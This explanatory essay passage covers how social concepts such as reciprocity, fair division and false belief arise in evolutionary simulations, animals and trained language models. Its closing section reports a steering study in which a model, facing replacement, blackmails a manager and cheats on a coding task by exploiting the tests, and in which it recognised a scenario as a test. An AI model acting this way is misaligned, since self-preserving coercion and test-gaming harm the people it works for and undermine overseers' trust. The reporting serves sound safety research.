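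The table gives the results for their basic network. Each random-draw figure is the most common test accuracy among weight settings that made no training mistakes. The gradient descent figures come from networks that used all the training images at each step.

| Training images | Digits, random draws | Digits, gradient descent | Clothing, random draws | Clothing, gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
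| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 31.7% | 58.8% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 62.1% | 76.5% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 67.3% | 76.4% |

Pakman and colleagues also tested a deeper network and a wider one, and trained all three networks with SGD as well. Gradient learning's advantage shrank in all 12 comparisons between 30 and 300 images. Between 300 and 600 images, it shrank in eight and grew slightly or moderately in four. At 600 images, gradient learning was still ahead by 5.4 to 13.5 percentage points. These results support the idea that training and blind sampling become more alike as data grows, but they don't show that the two ever become the same.

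The amount of data may not fully explain the disagreement. Network size may also matter, since Yang and colleagues found a smaller advantage for random solutions in wider networks. Pakman and colleagues also point out that the weights in their networks had only two possible values, whereas the weights in typical networks vary continuously.

Training doesn't always find better solutions than blind sampling would. *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?* studies grokking, where a network fits its training data long before it starts to generalise. The paper compares this to cooling a liquid so quickly that it becomes glass instead of a crystal. Gradient methods can get trapped in solutions that fit the data but generalise badly. By contrast, *From Spin Glass Theory to Optimization in High Dimensions* (2026) describes rare regions of weight space that attract many local search methods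 and contain solutions that generalise well. A training method that tends to reach such regions could find solutions that generalise better than a typical random one, as SGD did for Peleg and Hein.

Many of these networks are tiny. The handwritten-digit networks whose sizes Peleg and Hein list had between 198 and 43,746 weights, and the largest one Pakman and colleagues used had 151,862. Pythia 31M, itself small for a language model, has about 200 times as many weights as that. The tasks, such as telling a 0 from a 7, were also much simpler than anything social. High accuracy on new images doesn't show which concepts a network uses, and none of these experiments looked for social ones.

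If the volume hypothesis is right, the network that learned about signal Z from a thousand exchanges probably learned the function that ignores waivers, because that function is simpler. If the training method has its own bias toward certain functions, the outcome is harder to predict. Adding exchanges in which neighbours waived the obligation would help in either case, because a network that ignored waivers would then make mistakes that training could correct.

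### A proof that learning from data is intractable

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), Iris van Rooij and colleagues claim to have proved that no amount of data of this kind would be enough in practice. They argue that achieving human-like intelligence by learning from data is intractable, meaning the time required grows so fast with the size of the problem that no realistic computer could finish. If they are right, training is no more practical than blind search as a way to produce human-like behaviour as a whole, although a trained system might still learn a single social concept.

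By one estimate, a fifteen-minute conversation has about 10<sup>270</sup> possible situations. Just 900 successive choices between two words give about that many sequences. No one could collect an example of each situation, so a learner has to generalise from a tiny fraction of them.

*counting arguments and ai* treats the proof as another counting argument. It replies that behaviours resemble one another, and that nearly all of those 10<sup>270</sup> possibilities are nonsense that no sensible method would ever produce. If the proof's reasoning held, it argues, phone autocorrect could not work better than chance, since it also faces too many possibilities to check one by one. This is a good reply to an argument based only on the number of possibilities. The network that learned addition from 992 examples also generalised to an enormous number of problems it had never seen.

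But the proof depends on more than the number of situations. According to the proof, an efficient way to learn human-like behaviour from examples would also give a fast solution to a problem that computer scientists believe has none. This kind of argument is called a reduction.

Michael Guerzhoy objects to this step in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable* (2024). He argues that the proof makes an unjustified assumption about the data's distribution, meaning which situations occur and which behaviour goes with each. The proof in effect requires the learner to handle any distribution, but a system that learns from people only has to handle the one people produce. Guerzhoy adds that a repaired proof would have to define "human-like" precisely and account for the biases of particular learning systems, such as a tendency to learn simple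 functions.

An artificial puzzle shows how much the distribution matters. Suppose each situation consists of 900 yes-or-no features, all as random as coin flips, and the correct response is "yes" if an odd number of features in some secret group are present. The rule is short, but a learner that has identified all but one feature in the group still does no better than chance. Being close doesn't help it, just as it doesn't help the searcher who learns only whether the whole of "origins" is right. Algebra can solve the puzzle quickly if all the examples are accurate, but nobody knows a fast method if a fixed share of them contain errors.

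Human behaviour would be just as hard to learn if it followed rules of this kind, but promising, at least, does not seem to follow them. A learner can predict people better than chance just by noticing that they usually do what they promised. Its predictions improve when it learns to track who made the promise, and again when it learns that the promisee can waive it. Guerzhoy's objection removes the assumption the proof needs to rule out learning all human behaviour step by step like this, though it doesn't prove that a system could do so.

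## Social behaviour that evolves or is learned without human examples

A system that learns from records of people can learn to make promises from people who already keep them. To study how social behaviour might start without such examples, researchers fill a simulated world with agents that act at random, let them interact, and select or train the ones that do well. These searches reward partial success, and the rewards depend on the payoffs of a game and on how the other agents behave. The researchers choose the game, so the results depend on what they build into it.

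### Evolving strategies from random strings

Axelrod's 1987 experiment started with 20 random strings in the 70-bit coding described earlier. Each string played 151 moves of the Prisoner's Dilemma against each of eight opponents. Average scorers mated once, strings one standard deviation above the average mated twice, and strings one standard deviation below it did not mate. Each pair had two offspring that combined parts of both parents' strings, with about one random bit change for every two offspring. Axelrod did 40 runs of 50 generations each.

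Most runs produced strategies that resembled tit for tat and scored about as well. These strategies made the same choice as tit for tat 95% of the time. Each run tested at most 1,000 of about 10<sup>21</sup> possible strategies, and a random sample of that size would have only about a one in 300 chance of including one that plays exactly like tit for tat.

Resembling tit for tat is much easier than matching it exactly, though. Axelrod lists five habits that the vast majority of evolved strategies shared, such as cooperating after three rounds of mutual cooperation and defecting after the other player defects without provocation. Each habit fixes one bit, so one random string in 32 has all five, and nearly half of random starting populations would contain such a string. The 95% figure probably also counts a few situations many times, because the evolved strategies cooperated almost continuously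 with seven of the eight opponents. Selection mainly had to spread these habits through the population and adapt the rest of the string to them.

The eight opponents also reflected human ideas about how to play, because Axelrod chose them from the entries people had submitted to his second tournament. In ten further runs, he removed them and let the evolving strategies play only one another. At first, cooperation declined, because few strategies responded to what their partner did, and defecting is the best reply to an unresponsive partner. After ten or twenty generations, the trend typically reversed. Some strategies had begun to return whatever cooperation they found, and these did well with each other without letting defectors exploit them for long. These runs are better evidence that rung 1, responding differently depending on what another agent did, can arise without human examples.

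In 11 of the 40 original runs, the typical strategy did substantially better than the reciprocal strategy tit for tat. It defected on the first move, used the reply to identify the one opponent it could exploit, and went back to cooperating with most of the others. When Axelrod gave each offspring only one parent, such strategies became typical in 5 of 40 runs. He thinks the other populations got stuck. Once a population relies on reciprocity, an early defection lowers a strategy's score unless the strategy can already use the information it gains, so small changes don't lead from one way of playing to the other.

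Later simulations, reported in *The world of strategies with memory* (2019), began with every strategy that remembers up to two rounds, so the outcome did not depend on a random choice of starting strategies. Strategies prone to cooperation came to dominate. *Critical Dynamics in the Evolution of Stochastic Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Iliopoulos, Hintze and Adami, 2010) found that evolution could lead to either cooperation or defection, depending on memory, the mutation rate and how quickly new players replaced old ones. *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies* (Glynatsi, Knight and Harper, 2024) compared 195 strategies in thousands of tournaments and found none that did well in all of them.

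Axelrod supplied the game, its payoffs and the guarantee that the same players would keep meeting. He also supplied much of rung 2 (recognising individuals and their past conduct), because no strategy had to identify its opponent.

### How much of strategy space is cooperative and stable

Axelrod's strategies always made a definite choice. Stewart and Plotkin (2014), in *The collapse of cooperation in evolving games*, studied strategies that cooperate with some probability after each possible outcome of the previous round. A strategy therefore consists of four numbers between 0 and 1:

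- p<sub>cc</sub>, the chance of cooperating after both players cooperated;
- p<sub>cd</sub>, the chance after it cooperated and the other player defected;
- p<sub>dc</sub>, the chance after it defected and the other player cooperated;
- p<sub>dd</sub>, the chance after both defected.

In their version of the game, a player who cooperates pays a cost C to give the other player a benefit B. A strategy is robust if natural selection favours no mutant that appears in a population where everyone else uses the strategy. A population cooperates steadily only if p<sub>cc</sub> is 1, and a strategy of this kind is robust if it meets two conditions:

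p<sub>dc</sub> < (B/C)(1 − p<sub>cd</sub>)

p<sub>dd</sub> < (B/C − 1)(1 − p<sub>cd</sub>)

A strategy that always forgives has a p<sub>cd</sub> of 1, which makes both right-hand sides zero. No such strategy is therefore robust, because defectors could exploit it indefinitely. A larger benefit relaxes both conditions. Steady defection requires p<sub>dd</sub> to be 0 and has two similar conditions. The volume that each pair of conditions encloses gives the share of strategies of each type that are robust.

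| Benefit divided by cost | Steadily cooperating strategies that are robust | Steadily defecting strategies that are robust |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 71% | 13% |
| 2 | 46% | 21% |
| 1.5 | 21% | 30% |
| 1.2 | 8% | 39% |

A random cooperating strategy is much more likely to be stable than a random defecting one when the benefit of cooperation is three times what the cooperator gives up, but the reverse is true when the benefit is only slightly more than what the cooperator gives up.

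These figures are shares of strategies that already have a p<sub>cc</sub> of exactly 1 or a p<sub>dd</sub> of exactly 0. If all four numbers are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, p<sub>cc</sub> has only a 1% chance of being within 0.01 of 1, so random strategies rarely cooperate steadily. Yet when Stewart and Plotkin simulated evolution with mutants drawn from the whole space, populations spent more than 97% of the time using strategies that steadily cooperate, steadily defect or alternate between the two. These strategies cover about 2% of the space, counting everything within 0.01 of them.

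Stewart and Plotkin (2013), in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, found that among cooperative strategies, selection favours generous ones, which return cooperation but punish defection only mildly. Except when they were very small, populations spent more than 100 times as long near one set of robust generous strategies as expected by chance alone.

Smaller groups and longer memories also favour cooperation. In *Small games and long memories promote cooperation*, Stewart and Plotkin (2014) studied groups of n players who can each give up C to add B to a pool that everyone shares equally. A player who stops contributing saves C but loses their share of B, so they gain C − B/n. If B is 1.2 and C is 1, the gain is 0.4 in a pair and 0.88 in a group of ten. Longer memory helps because it lets players punish rare defections more effectively.

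They then let memory evolve in populations of ten, with the same B and C. When the players met in pairs, defectors dominated at first, but then longer memories evolved and cooperators took over. When all ten played together, defection stayed more common and memory had reached only two rounds after 50,000 generations.

All of these simulations kept the payoffs fixed. When Stewart and Plotkin let payoffs evolve as well, cooperation collapsed. They started with a benefit of 3 and a cost of 1, and assumed that each further unit of cost added 1.25 units of benefit. Selection initially favoured increases in both, because mutual cooperation yields the benefit minus the cost. But by the time the cost reaches 10, the benefit is 14.25 and the ratio of benefit to cost has fallen from 3 to about 1.4. At that ratio, robust defecting strategies outnumber robust cooperating ones. Cooperation survived when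 the benefit could increase at no extra cost. Whether a population cooperates can therefore depend on which payoffs the designer chooses, or on how the designer lets them change.

### Equal division from random demands

Researchers study fairness with a different game, in which two players with equal claims each demand a share of something without knowing the other's demand. If the demands add up to no more than the whole, both players get what they asked for. Otherwise, neither gets anything. In *Bargaining with Neighbors*, Alexander and Skyrms (1999) simulated large populations that played this game with ten dimes, so a player could demand any whole number from 0 to 10.

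In their basic model, players meet at random and successful demands spread, either because successful players have more offspring or because others imitate them:

new share of the population = old share × (average payoff to that demand ÷ average payoff to everyone)

They ran this model from 100,000 random starting populations.

| Final state | Number of runs |
|---|---|
| Everyone demands 5 | 62,209 |
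| Some demand 4 and others 6 | 27,469 |
| Some demand 3 and others 7 | 8,801 |
| Some demand 2 and others 8 | 1,483 |
| Some demand 1 and others 9 | 38 |

A population with unequal demands can be stable. Suppose two thirds of players demand 4 and one third demand 6. Those who demand 4 always get it. Those who demand 6 get it only from the two thirds who demand 4, so they also average 4. A newcomer who demands 5 can make a deal with the same two thirds but averages only about 3.3, so that demand dies out. Everyone would be better off if all players demanded 5.

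The share of runs that ended in equal division stayed between 57% and 63% when Alexander and Skyrms divided the money into larger or smaller units. It depends more on how the starting populations are drawn. *The (spatial) evolution of the equal split* explains that these models pick the starting proportion of players making each demand at random, so some demands may be far more common than others at the start. If each of 10,000 players instead picked one of the eleven demands independently, with equal chances, each demand would start with about one eleventh of the population. When all demands start out equally common, applying the formula repeatedly leads to everyone demanding 5, so nearly all populations drawn this way should end in equal division.

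Random experimentation can move an unequal population towards equal division, but only slowly. In a population of 10,000 split between players who demand 4 and players who demand 6, Alexander and Skyrms calculate that 1,334 of those who demand 6 would have to try demanding 5 at the same time. A player who demands 5 would then find compatible partners slightly more than 80% of the time and receive just over 4 on average.

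Equal dividers don't need such a coincidence if they tend to meet each other. Suppose a fixed fraction of each player's meetings are with someone who makes the same demand, and the rest are random. In the population split between 4 and 6, a rare player who demands 5 does better than the others once this fraction exceeds 2/15 (about 13%). Above about 17%, equal dividers can invade every unequal population in the table.

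Playing with fixed neighbours has a similar effect. Alexander and Skyrms placed 10,000 players on a grid. Each played with eight neighbours, then copied the most successful one if that neighbour had done better. Equal division took over in more than 99.5% of runs, after about 16 generations on average. In the exceptions, fewer than 17 of the 10,000 players had demanded 5 at the start. To check that the result came from the fixed neighbours rather than the copying rule, Alexander and Skyrms gave players new random partners each generation, and the share of runs ending in equal division fell to 68%.

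Equal division spreads on the grid because players who demand 5 earn more than players who demand 6 at the border between an equal group and an unequal one. A player on the border who demands 6 earns nothing from three neighbours who demand 5, and so earns only 30 even if the other five all demand 4. A neighbouring player who demands 5 earns 35, with 25 coming from five others who demand 5 and 10 from two who demand 4. The border therefore moves into the unequal group.

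Genetics may change these results considerably. The formula assumes that demands pass unchanged from one generation to the next, which suits imitation better than sexual reproduction. *Sex and the Evolution of Fair-Dealing* reports a "very different picture" for a similar bargaining game when the model includes the genes behind each demand.

Alexander's *Evolutionary Explanations of Distributive Justice* describes models of this kind as attempts to explain our willingness to follow principles of justice. The simulated players have nothing like that willingness. Each is a single number, and a player who demands 5 does so whatever anyone else has done, so the players don't even reach rung 1. The population comes to behave as if it had a norm, although no player represents the norm or objects when another breaks it.

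### Agents that dislike inequality

In *Egalitarianism and Evolution*, Torsell gives players a preference instead of a fixed demand. Players can demand a low, medium or high share of a good, for example 2.5, 5 or 7.5 out of 10. Selfish players care only about their own share, while fair-minded players value their own share minus a fraction, such as a quarter, of the difference between the two shares. The same two players bargain repeatedly, and each learns by choosing the best reply to their partner's past demands. Selection then favours whichever type collects more of the good, regardless of the players' preferences.

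Fair-minded players replaced selfish ones under a broad range of assumptions, as long as some fair-minded players were present at the start. Part of the reason may be that they are slower to give in. If a partner demands either 5 or 7.5, a selfish player settles for 2.5 once they expect the partner to demand 7.5 more than half the time. For a fair-minded player, getting 2.5 while the partner gets 7.5 is worth only 1.25, so they keep demanding 5 until they expect the high demand more than 71% of the time. This gives their partner more time to learn that asking for more than half doesn't work. Torsell finds that the result depends on this kind of learning, including how quickly different pairs settle and on what terms.

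These players compare their own share with someone else's, which brings them closer to fairness than a player who always demands 5. But Torsell built that comparison into their preferences. The model shows that a dislike of inequality can spread once it exists, but not how likely it is to appear.

### Learning by trial and error

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that bring reward. Duéñez-Guzmán, Sadedin and colleagues (2024) explain in *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence* that this can fail for complicated skills in the same way as guessing a word without partial credit. For example, a chess beginner who played only against a grandmaster would lose every game and learn nothing.

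Other learning agents can provide the missing intermediate steps. When beginners play each other, some of them win, and each improvement makes the others' task slightly harder. Agents can also start learning from each other without special instructions, for example by following a more knowledgeable agent through a maze. However, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues report that most of these systems settle into a fixed or repeating pattern, after which nothing new appears. Competition alone also often fails to produce cooperation that would benefit everyone.

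Köster and colleagues trained agents to follow and enforce rules in *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (2022). The agents gathered several kinds of berries, one of them poisonous. The poison acted only after a delay, so the agents had trouble learning what had harmed them. They learned to avoid the poisonous berry better when it was taboo, meaning that other agents punished those that ate it. A second taboo, against a harmless berry, improved the group's results further because it gave agents more practice at enforcing rules.

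This behaviour resembles rung 4, holding a norm that binds others too, because the agents punished others for eating a harmless berry. But the researchers wrote the taboos, made offenders visible and rewarded agents for punishing them. An agent could learn to do all this for the reward, without any idea that the offender had done wrong. A harder test would let agents invent their own rule and check whether they still enforced it when doing so reduced their reward.

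Trade has emerged in a similar way. In *Emergent Bartering Behaviour in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Johanson and colleagues let agents produce, exchange and consume goods. Prices responded to supply and demand in the directions that economics predicts, and some agents learned to carry goods from where they were cheap to where they were expensive. The researchers had not programmed the prices or the merchant behaviour, but they had given the agents different tastes, different abilities and special actions for bartering. They found that changes to the rewards or the bartering actions could prevent trade. Bartering on the spot also requires no promise, because neither party has to wait for the other to deliver.

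### Animals as separate runs of evolution

Animals evolved social behaviour without a researcher choosing the payoffs, and lineages that separated long ago can serve as partly independent runs of evolution. *The evolution of cooperation* used the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma to show how reciprocity could start in an asocial world, and considered organisms from bacteria to primates.

Some cooperation in nature requires no concepts. Stewart and Plotkin discuss marine bacteria that release molecules for collecting iron. Neighbouring bacteria can use the iron whether or not they contributed, and free-riders are often common. This interaction resembles the games in the simulations, but the bacteria keep no record of which of them contributed.

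Rung 1 seems to have evolved in species other than humans, although how often is disputed. Vampire bats, for example, regurgitate blood for hungry roost-mates and tend to feed those that have fed them. They may remember favours, or they may feed relatives or the bats they spend the most time with. Biologists have to separate these explanations before they can count the bats as an example of reciprocity, whereas Axelrod could read a strategy's rules directly from its table.

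The evidence for rung 2 is stronger. Some paper wasps recognise individual nestmates by their facial markings, which suggests that individual recognition doesn't require a large brain. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues explain that this ability should be useful in groups that stay together, because an animal that can tell its companions apart can cooperate with some and avoid others. Selective cheating then becomes worthwhile, which favours animals that can detect cheats. According to the social brain hypothesis, this kind of escalation helped drive the evolution of intelligence. Many groups don't reach this stage, because animals can, for example, respond to alarm signals without knowing who gave them.

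Some animals also behave as if they had reached rung 3, representing what another agent believes or wants. Gerrans (2023), in *Cecelia Heyes's Cognitive Gadgets*, describes experiments like the earlier moved-token example. When a person returns after someone else has moved an object, chimpanzees and human infants quickly look towards where the person last saw it. Scrub jays retrieve hidden food only when other jays aren't watching, and some wrasse, which are fish, also appear to deceive. Birds and mammals last shared an ancestor more than 300 million years ago, and mammals and wrasse earlier still, so any such ability probably evolved more than once.

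The psychologist Cecilia Heyes doubts that these animals represent beliefs. She suggests that the chimpanzee links the person with the place where they last looked at the object, and recalls that link when the person returns. This would let it predict the person's behaviour without any idea of what they think. Gerrans notes that her approach needs a separate explanation for each experiment, which some researchers find untidy, but if simple associations explain the behaviour, there is no need to assume anything more. To decide between the two views, researchers need situations in which the association and the belief predict different behaviour, such as one in which someone has heard a false report. If Heyes is right, skill at predicting others has evolved repeatedly, but humans are the only clear example of a species with the concept of belief.

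### Concepts that people teach each other

Heyes also argues that genes don't supply the human concept of belief. She compares mind-reading with reading print. Literate adults have brain circuits specialised for print, but writing is too recent for those circuits to have evolved genetically. They develop through general learning abilities and a lot of teaching. According to Gerrans, Heyes thinks children similarly learn to read minds from people who constantly talk about what others think and want. Phrases such as "she thinks that" give them a way to describe beliefs, including false ones.

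The rival view, common in evolutionary psychology, is that people are born with a specialised system for understanding minds and that experience only triggers it. Its supporters argue that children see and hear too little to work out so much so quickly. Infants' early looking behaviour seems to support this view. But children start giving explicit explanations, such as "she thinks he thinks the teddy bear is in the toybox", only around primary school age, and this long gap needs explaining if infants already understand beliefs.

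If Heyes is right, far less has to arise by chance in any one mind. She thinks a newborn may need only a slight tendency to look at anything arranged roughly like a face, a few similar biases, and general abilities to learn and remember. Untrained image networks contain face-selective units, which suggests that random wiring might even help produce the tendency to look at faces. But the newborn would have to get the rest of the concept from a community that already had it.

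On Heyes's account, the community itself got the concept through cultural evolution, as each generation passed on and sometimes improved ways of talking and thinking about minds. This is cumulative selection again, but acting on culture instead of genes. If she is right, the relevant probability is that a whole population develops language, teaching and long childhoods, which is very different from the probability that one random mind contains a representation of belief.

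Heyes's main examples are imitation, language and mind-reading, so her argument doesn't settle where promising or ownership comes from. But those two look even more dependent on culture than her examples, especially if Hume was right about promises.

### Why similar animals are limited evidence

Abilities that evolved repeatedly are more likely to be easy to reach than abilities that evolved once. But animal lineages are not independent samples of possible minds. The last common ancestor of chimpanzees and scrub jays already had a brain, eyes, memory and the ability to learn from rewards. If both lineages later evolved ways to track what others can see, that is some evidence about how often animals with those traits evolve this ability, but very little evidence about how likely the traits themselves were to arise.

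All known life also descends from a common ancestor on one planet, so we have no second origin of life to compare with ours. Every lineage inherited the same basic chemistry and genetic system, and animals live in a world where food is limited, bodies are separate and others can steal. A simulated world without scarcity or lasting individuals might give its inhabitants no use for ownership or reciprocity.

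Within these limits, the lower rungs recur most easily. Rung 1 has evolved in simulations when agents meet repeatedly, can respond to what a partner did, and gain enough from cooperation to offset what they give up. Rung 2 evolves in animals that benefit from treating particular companions differently, but designers build it into most of the simulations. The disputed cases of rung 3 all come from animals that compete with or depend on others whose behaviour they need to predict. None of the animals discussed here clearly reaches rung 4. For example, a jay that hides its food is protecting its own interests, which doesn't show that it thinks stealing is wrong.

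Humans are the only undisputed example of rung 4, and a single example is usually weak evidence of how often something happens. This one is weaker still because only beings with concepts like ours would ask how likely those concepts are. However rare such species are, any that ask the question will find at least one example in themselves.

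## Social concepts in systems trained on human records

When asked about a broken promise, a current language model can usually identify who wronged whom and whether the excuse is good enough. People wrote most of the text that these models learn from, and it is full of promises, debts, accusations and apologies. Language models are therefore not a second example of rung 4, since they no more developed the concept of a promise independently than a child who learned it from their parents.

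Chance still plays a part, because training starts from random weights. But models that start from different random weights and learn from similar text tend to develop similar social abilities, so the text seems to matter far more than chance. This fits the earlier result that any measure that makes an otherwise improbable concept likely must contain a lot of information, and here most of that information is in the text.

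### What predicting a sentence requires

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token in a huge collection of documents. Its error for each token is −log<sub>2</sub> p, where p is the probability it gave that token. Suppose that one document contains this passage:

"Anji puts her token in the drawer and goes out. Bryce moves it to the jar. Anji comes back for her token and opens the"

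The next word is "drawer". A network that tracks only which containers the passage mentions might give "drawer" and "jar" a probability of 50% each, for an error of 1 bit. A network that tracks where the token really is might give "jar" 95% and "drawer" 5%, for an error of about 4.3 bits. A network that tracks where Anji expects the token to be might give "drawer" 95%, for an error of about 0.07 bits. When the next sentence is about where the token really is, the network that tracks its real location does best. To predict both kinds of sentence well, a network has to keep Anji's belief separate from the facts.

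The same goes for promises. If Anji promises Bryce a token, but he tells her to keep the token and she does, he is unlikely to be angry later in the story. A model that ignores waivers will predict such stories badly. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) also point out in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* that a frustrated customer writes differently from a satisfied one, so a model that represents the customer's frustration can probably predict their words better.

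However, a network may predict "drawer" by a shortcut, linking Anji with the last place she touched, which is how Heyes explains the behaviour of chimpanzees. A story in which Bryce phones Anji and falsely tells her that the token is in a vase would distinguish this shortcut from representing her beliefs, because the shortcut would still predict "drawer" when she should look in the vase. Training pushes a network to represent beliefs only to the extent that shortcuts fail on the training documents.

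### Tests of false belief

Researchers have argued about such shortcuts since they began giving language models the false-belief tests that psychologists use with children. Steele, Wen and Han (2026) summarise the early dispute in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*. Kosinski reported that GPT models solved standard tests about as often as young children, and argued that the ability had emerged from learning to predict language. Ullman replied in 2023 that the models' performance collapsed after small alterations that shouldn't trouble a person. An alteration might, for example, make a container transparent so that the character can see inside.

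Newer models do better, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the most capable ones match humans on many tests of this kind. But high scores don't always come from a coherent understanding of other minds. *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind* (Muchovej, Royka and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o, by then an older model, approximated human judgments on a simple task but failed a logically equivalent one. Its predictions of what people would do often didn't fit the beliefs and desires it attributed to them. *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?* (2025) reports that models could do well on existing tests after ordinary training on examples, without being trained to reason step by step about mental states.

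Two groups have studied when the ability appears during training. Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026), in *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, used 192 short passages in which one character moves an object and another either sees this or doesn't. They compared the probabilities a model assigned to the object's old and new locations as the next word. They tested the Pythia and Olmo2 model families at many points during training.

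The Pythia models, which had learned from about a tenth as much text, stayed at chance whatever their size, as did the smallest Olmo2 model. Only the Olmo2 models with 7 billion and 13 billion weights improved, and only late in their initial training. *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (2026), which also examines Olmo2, reports that a model needed 12.5% of its training data to do better than chance on false beliefs, about 25 times as much as it needed for a more basic language skill. The researchers checked that the test passages did not occur in the training data, so the model could not have memorised them.

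Even the successful models' answers depended heavily on wording. At the end of initial training, the two larger Olmo2 models that Rivière and colleagues tested did better than chance on false beliefs if the last sentence said where the character "thinks" the object is. If it said where the character "looks for" the object, they did worse than chance, usually choosing the real location. Models like these would probably have predicted that Anji opens the jar. Later training, which teaches a model to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer, greatly improved the 13-billion-weight model on these passages. But "thinks" also made models more likely to choose the old location when the character had seen the move. They seem to have learned partly that "thinks" often comes before a mistake, which is true of stories but isn't the same as working out what someone believes.

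These results also bear on Heyes's claim that children learn about minds from the way people talk. *Do Large Language Models Know What Humans Know?* (2022) describes a related view in which verbs such as "know" and "believe" play a part. Language models are a useful test of this view because they learn only from text. Trott, Taylor and colleagues tested 41 models in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*. According to Steele and colleagues' summary, larger models were more sensitive to what characters knew, but the statistics of language did not fully explain the effect in humans.

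### Finding a belief inside a model

Researchers look at a model's internal activity to see whether it represents a belief or relies on a shortcut. One method is to train a probe, a simple readout, to recover a piece of information from that activity. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes an early success, a 2024 study of two models with about 7 billion weights each. Probes could separately recover what a character in a story believed and what was really the case. The belief they recovered was less stable, and was affected by changes in wording that should not have mattered.

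As with the face-selective units in random networks, a successful probe doesn't show that the network uses the information, or even that training put it there. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (2026) reports a control experiment that probed small transformers for "beliefs", meaning probabilities about what comes next in a sequence. The probe recovered these well from trained networks, explaining 92.5% of their variation in the easiest setting, but its results were not reliably better than on untrained networks.

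Changing a model's internal activity gives stronger evidence. In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) gave Meta's open model Llama-3-70B simple stories in which two characters each fill a container with a drink. In one story, the first drink is beer and the second is coffee, and the right answer to a question about a character's belief is "coffee". In a second story, the right answer is "tea", the first drink mentioned. The researchers copied the model's internal activity at the last token of the second story into the same place in the first.

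When Prakash and colleagues copied activity from the later layers, the model answered "tea" in all 80 cases. When they copied it from certain earlier layers, the model consistently answered "beer", the wrong answer to both questions. The activity at that stage apparently specified "the first drink" rather than a particular drink, and the model then looked up the drink in that position, which was beer in the first story. They call this step a lookback. If a story says that one character can see what the other does, a further lookback retrieves what the observed character did and adds it to what the observer believes.

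Steele and colleagues looked for what separates belief from reality in the model, using stories in which, for example, Anna believes a cup is blue when it is really red. They found two small parts of the model's activity that affect its answers. The first holds a colour. Replacing it with the same part from a story about another colour changes the model's answer to that colour, but almost as strongly for questions about reality as for questions about belief. The second, which they call a router, determines whether the model answers from Anna's point of view or from the facts. Replacing it switches the answer between the two colours in the original story, without bringing in a colour from the story that supplied the replacement.

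Another experiment tested beliefs that the model has to infer. In each story, two people paint the same cup different colours and an observer sees only one of them do it. Changing which painter the observer saw changed the model's answer in 99% of cases. Three models with about 3 billion weights failed this test or gave answers that depended on the order of events, while three from different families with about 7 billion weights passed it in either order.

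These experiments meet more of the conditions for representation than probes do, because the models use the states that the researchers changed. They are good evidence for a limited form of rung 3. The stories were short and followed a few templates, Prakash and colleagues used only cases the model had answered correctly, and Steele and colleagues asked about simple properties of objects, mostly their colour, rather than what a character would do. It is also unclear to what extent models have separate machinery for social reasoning. In *On Emergent Social World Models* (2026), switching off subnetworks associated with reasoning about mental states did not clearly reduce scores on general language tests. But it also did not clearly harm understanding of what speakers imply any more than general language skill.

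### Emotion concepts and what they change

Sofroniew and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic studied emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the most capable models at the time. For each of 171 emotion words, they had the model write 1,200 short stories in which a character feels that emotion. They averaged the model's internal activity over each emotion's stories, then subtracted the average across emotions. This produced a list of numbers, called a vector, for each emotion. The vector can be used to measure how strongly the emotion is present in the model's activity, and it can also be added to that activity.

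Some of these emotions involve other people and norms. The vector for "guilty" makes the model more likely to produce words such as "conscience", "shame" and "blamed". The vectors also activate on text that doesn't name the emotion, such as a message from someone who forgot their mother's birthday and went to a party.

Word associations could explain much of this. In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) repeated part of the analysis with static word vectors, which give each word a fixed list of numbers based on the words it tends to appear with. He used stories written by another model, each about one of 12 emotions but never naming it. He averaged the vectors of each story's words, ignoring word order, and could identify the right emotion from that average 41% to 51% of the time, compared with about 8% for random guessing. Stories about grief share many words, even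 when they don't use the word "grief".

Sofroniew and colleagues have evidence that is harder to explain this way. In one test, a user says they have taken a painkiller and feel great. Changing only the dose, from 1,000 to a dangerous 8,000 milligrams, made the "terrified" vector more active in the model's later layers. They also added vectors to the model's activity or subtracted them, a method called steering, to test whether the vectors affect behaviour. Barenholtz accepts that his comparison can't account for such effects.

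In one steering experiment, the model repeatedly chose between two activities from a list of 64, and the researchers converted its choices into ratings like those of chess players. Being trusted with something important to someone had a rating of 2,465, while helping to defraud elderly people had a rating of 583. Adding the "blissful" vector while the model read about an activity raised that activity's rating by an average of 212 points, and adding the "hostile" vector lowered it by an average of 303.

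Two other experiments tested for misconduct. In the first, the model plays an assistant at a company that is about to replace it. It learns from emails that the manager responsible for replacing it is having an affair, which gives it a chance to blackmail him. In the second, the model has to write a program that adds up lists of numbers faster than is realistically possible. It can admit failure or cheat with a shortcut that works only on lists like those in the tests. The table shows how often the model misbehaved when the researchers added or subtracted a vector at 5% of the typical strength of the model's activity.

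| Change to the model's activity | Blackmail | Cheating on the program |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
| "Desperate" added | 72% | 100% |
| "Calm" subtracted | 66% | 100% |
| "Desperate" subtracted | 0% | 0% |
| "Calm" added | 0% | 0% |

The blackmail figures come from an earlier version of the model, because the final version too often recognised the scenario as a test. Desperation and calm need not involve anyone else, so these results are more relevant to emotion than to fairness or promises. The researchers don't claim that the model feels anything.

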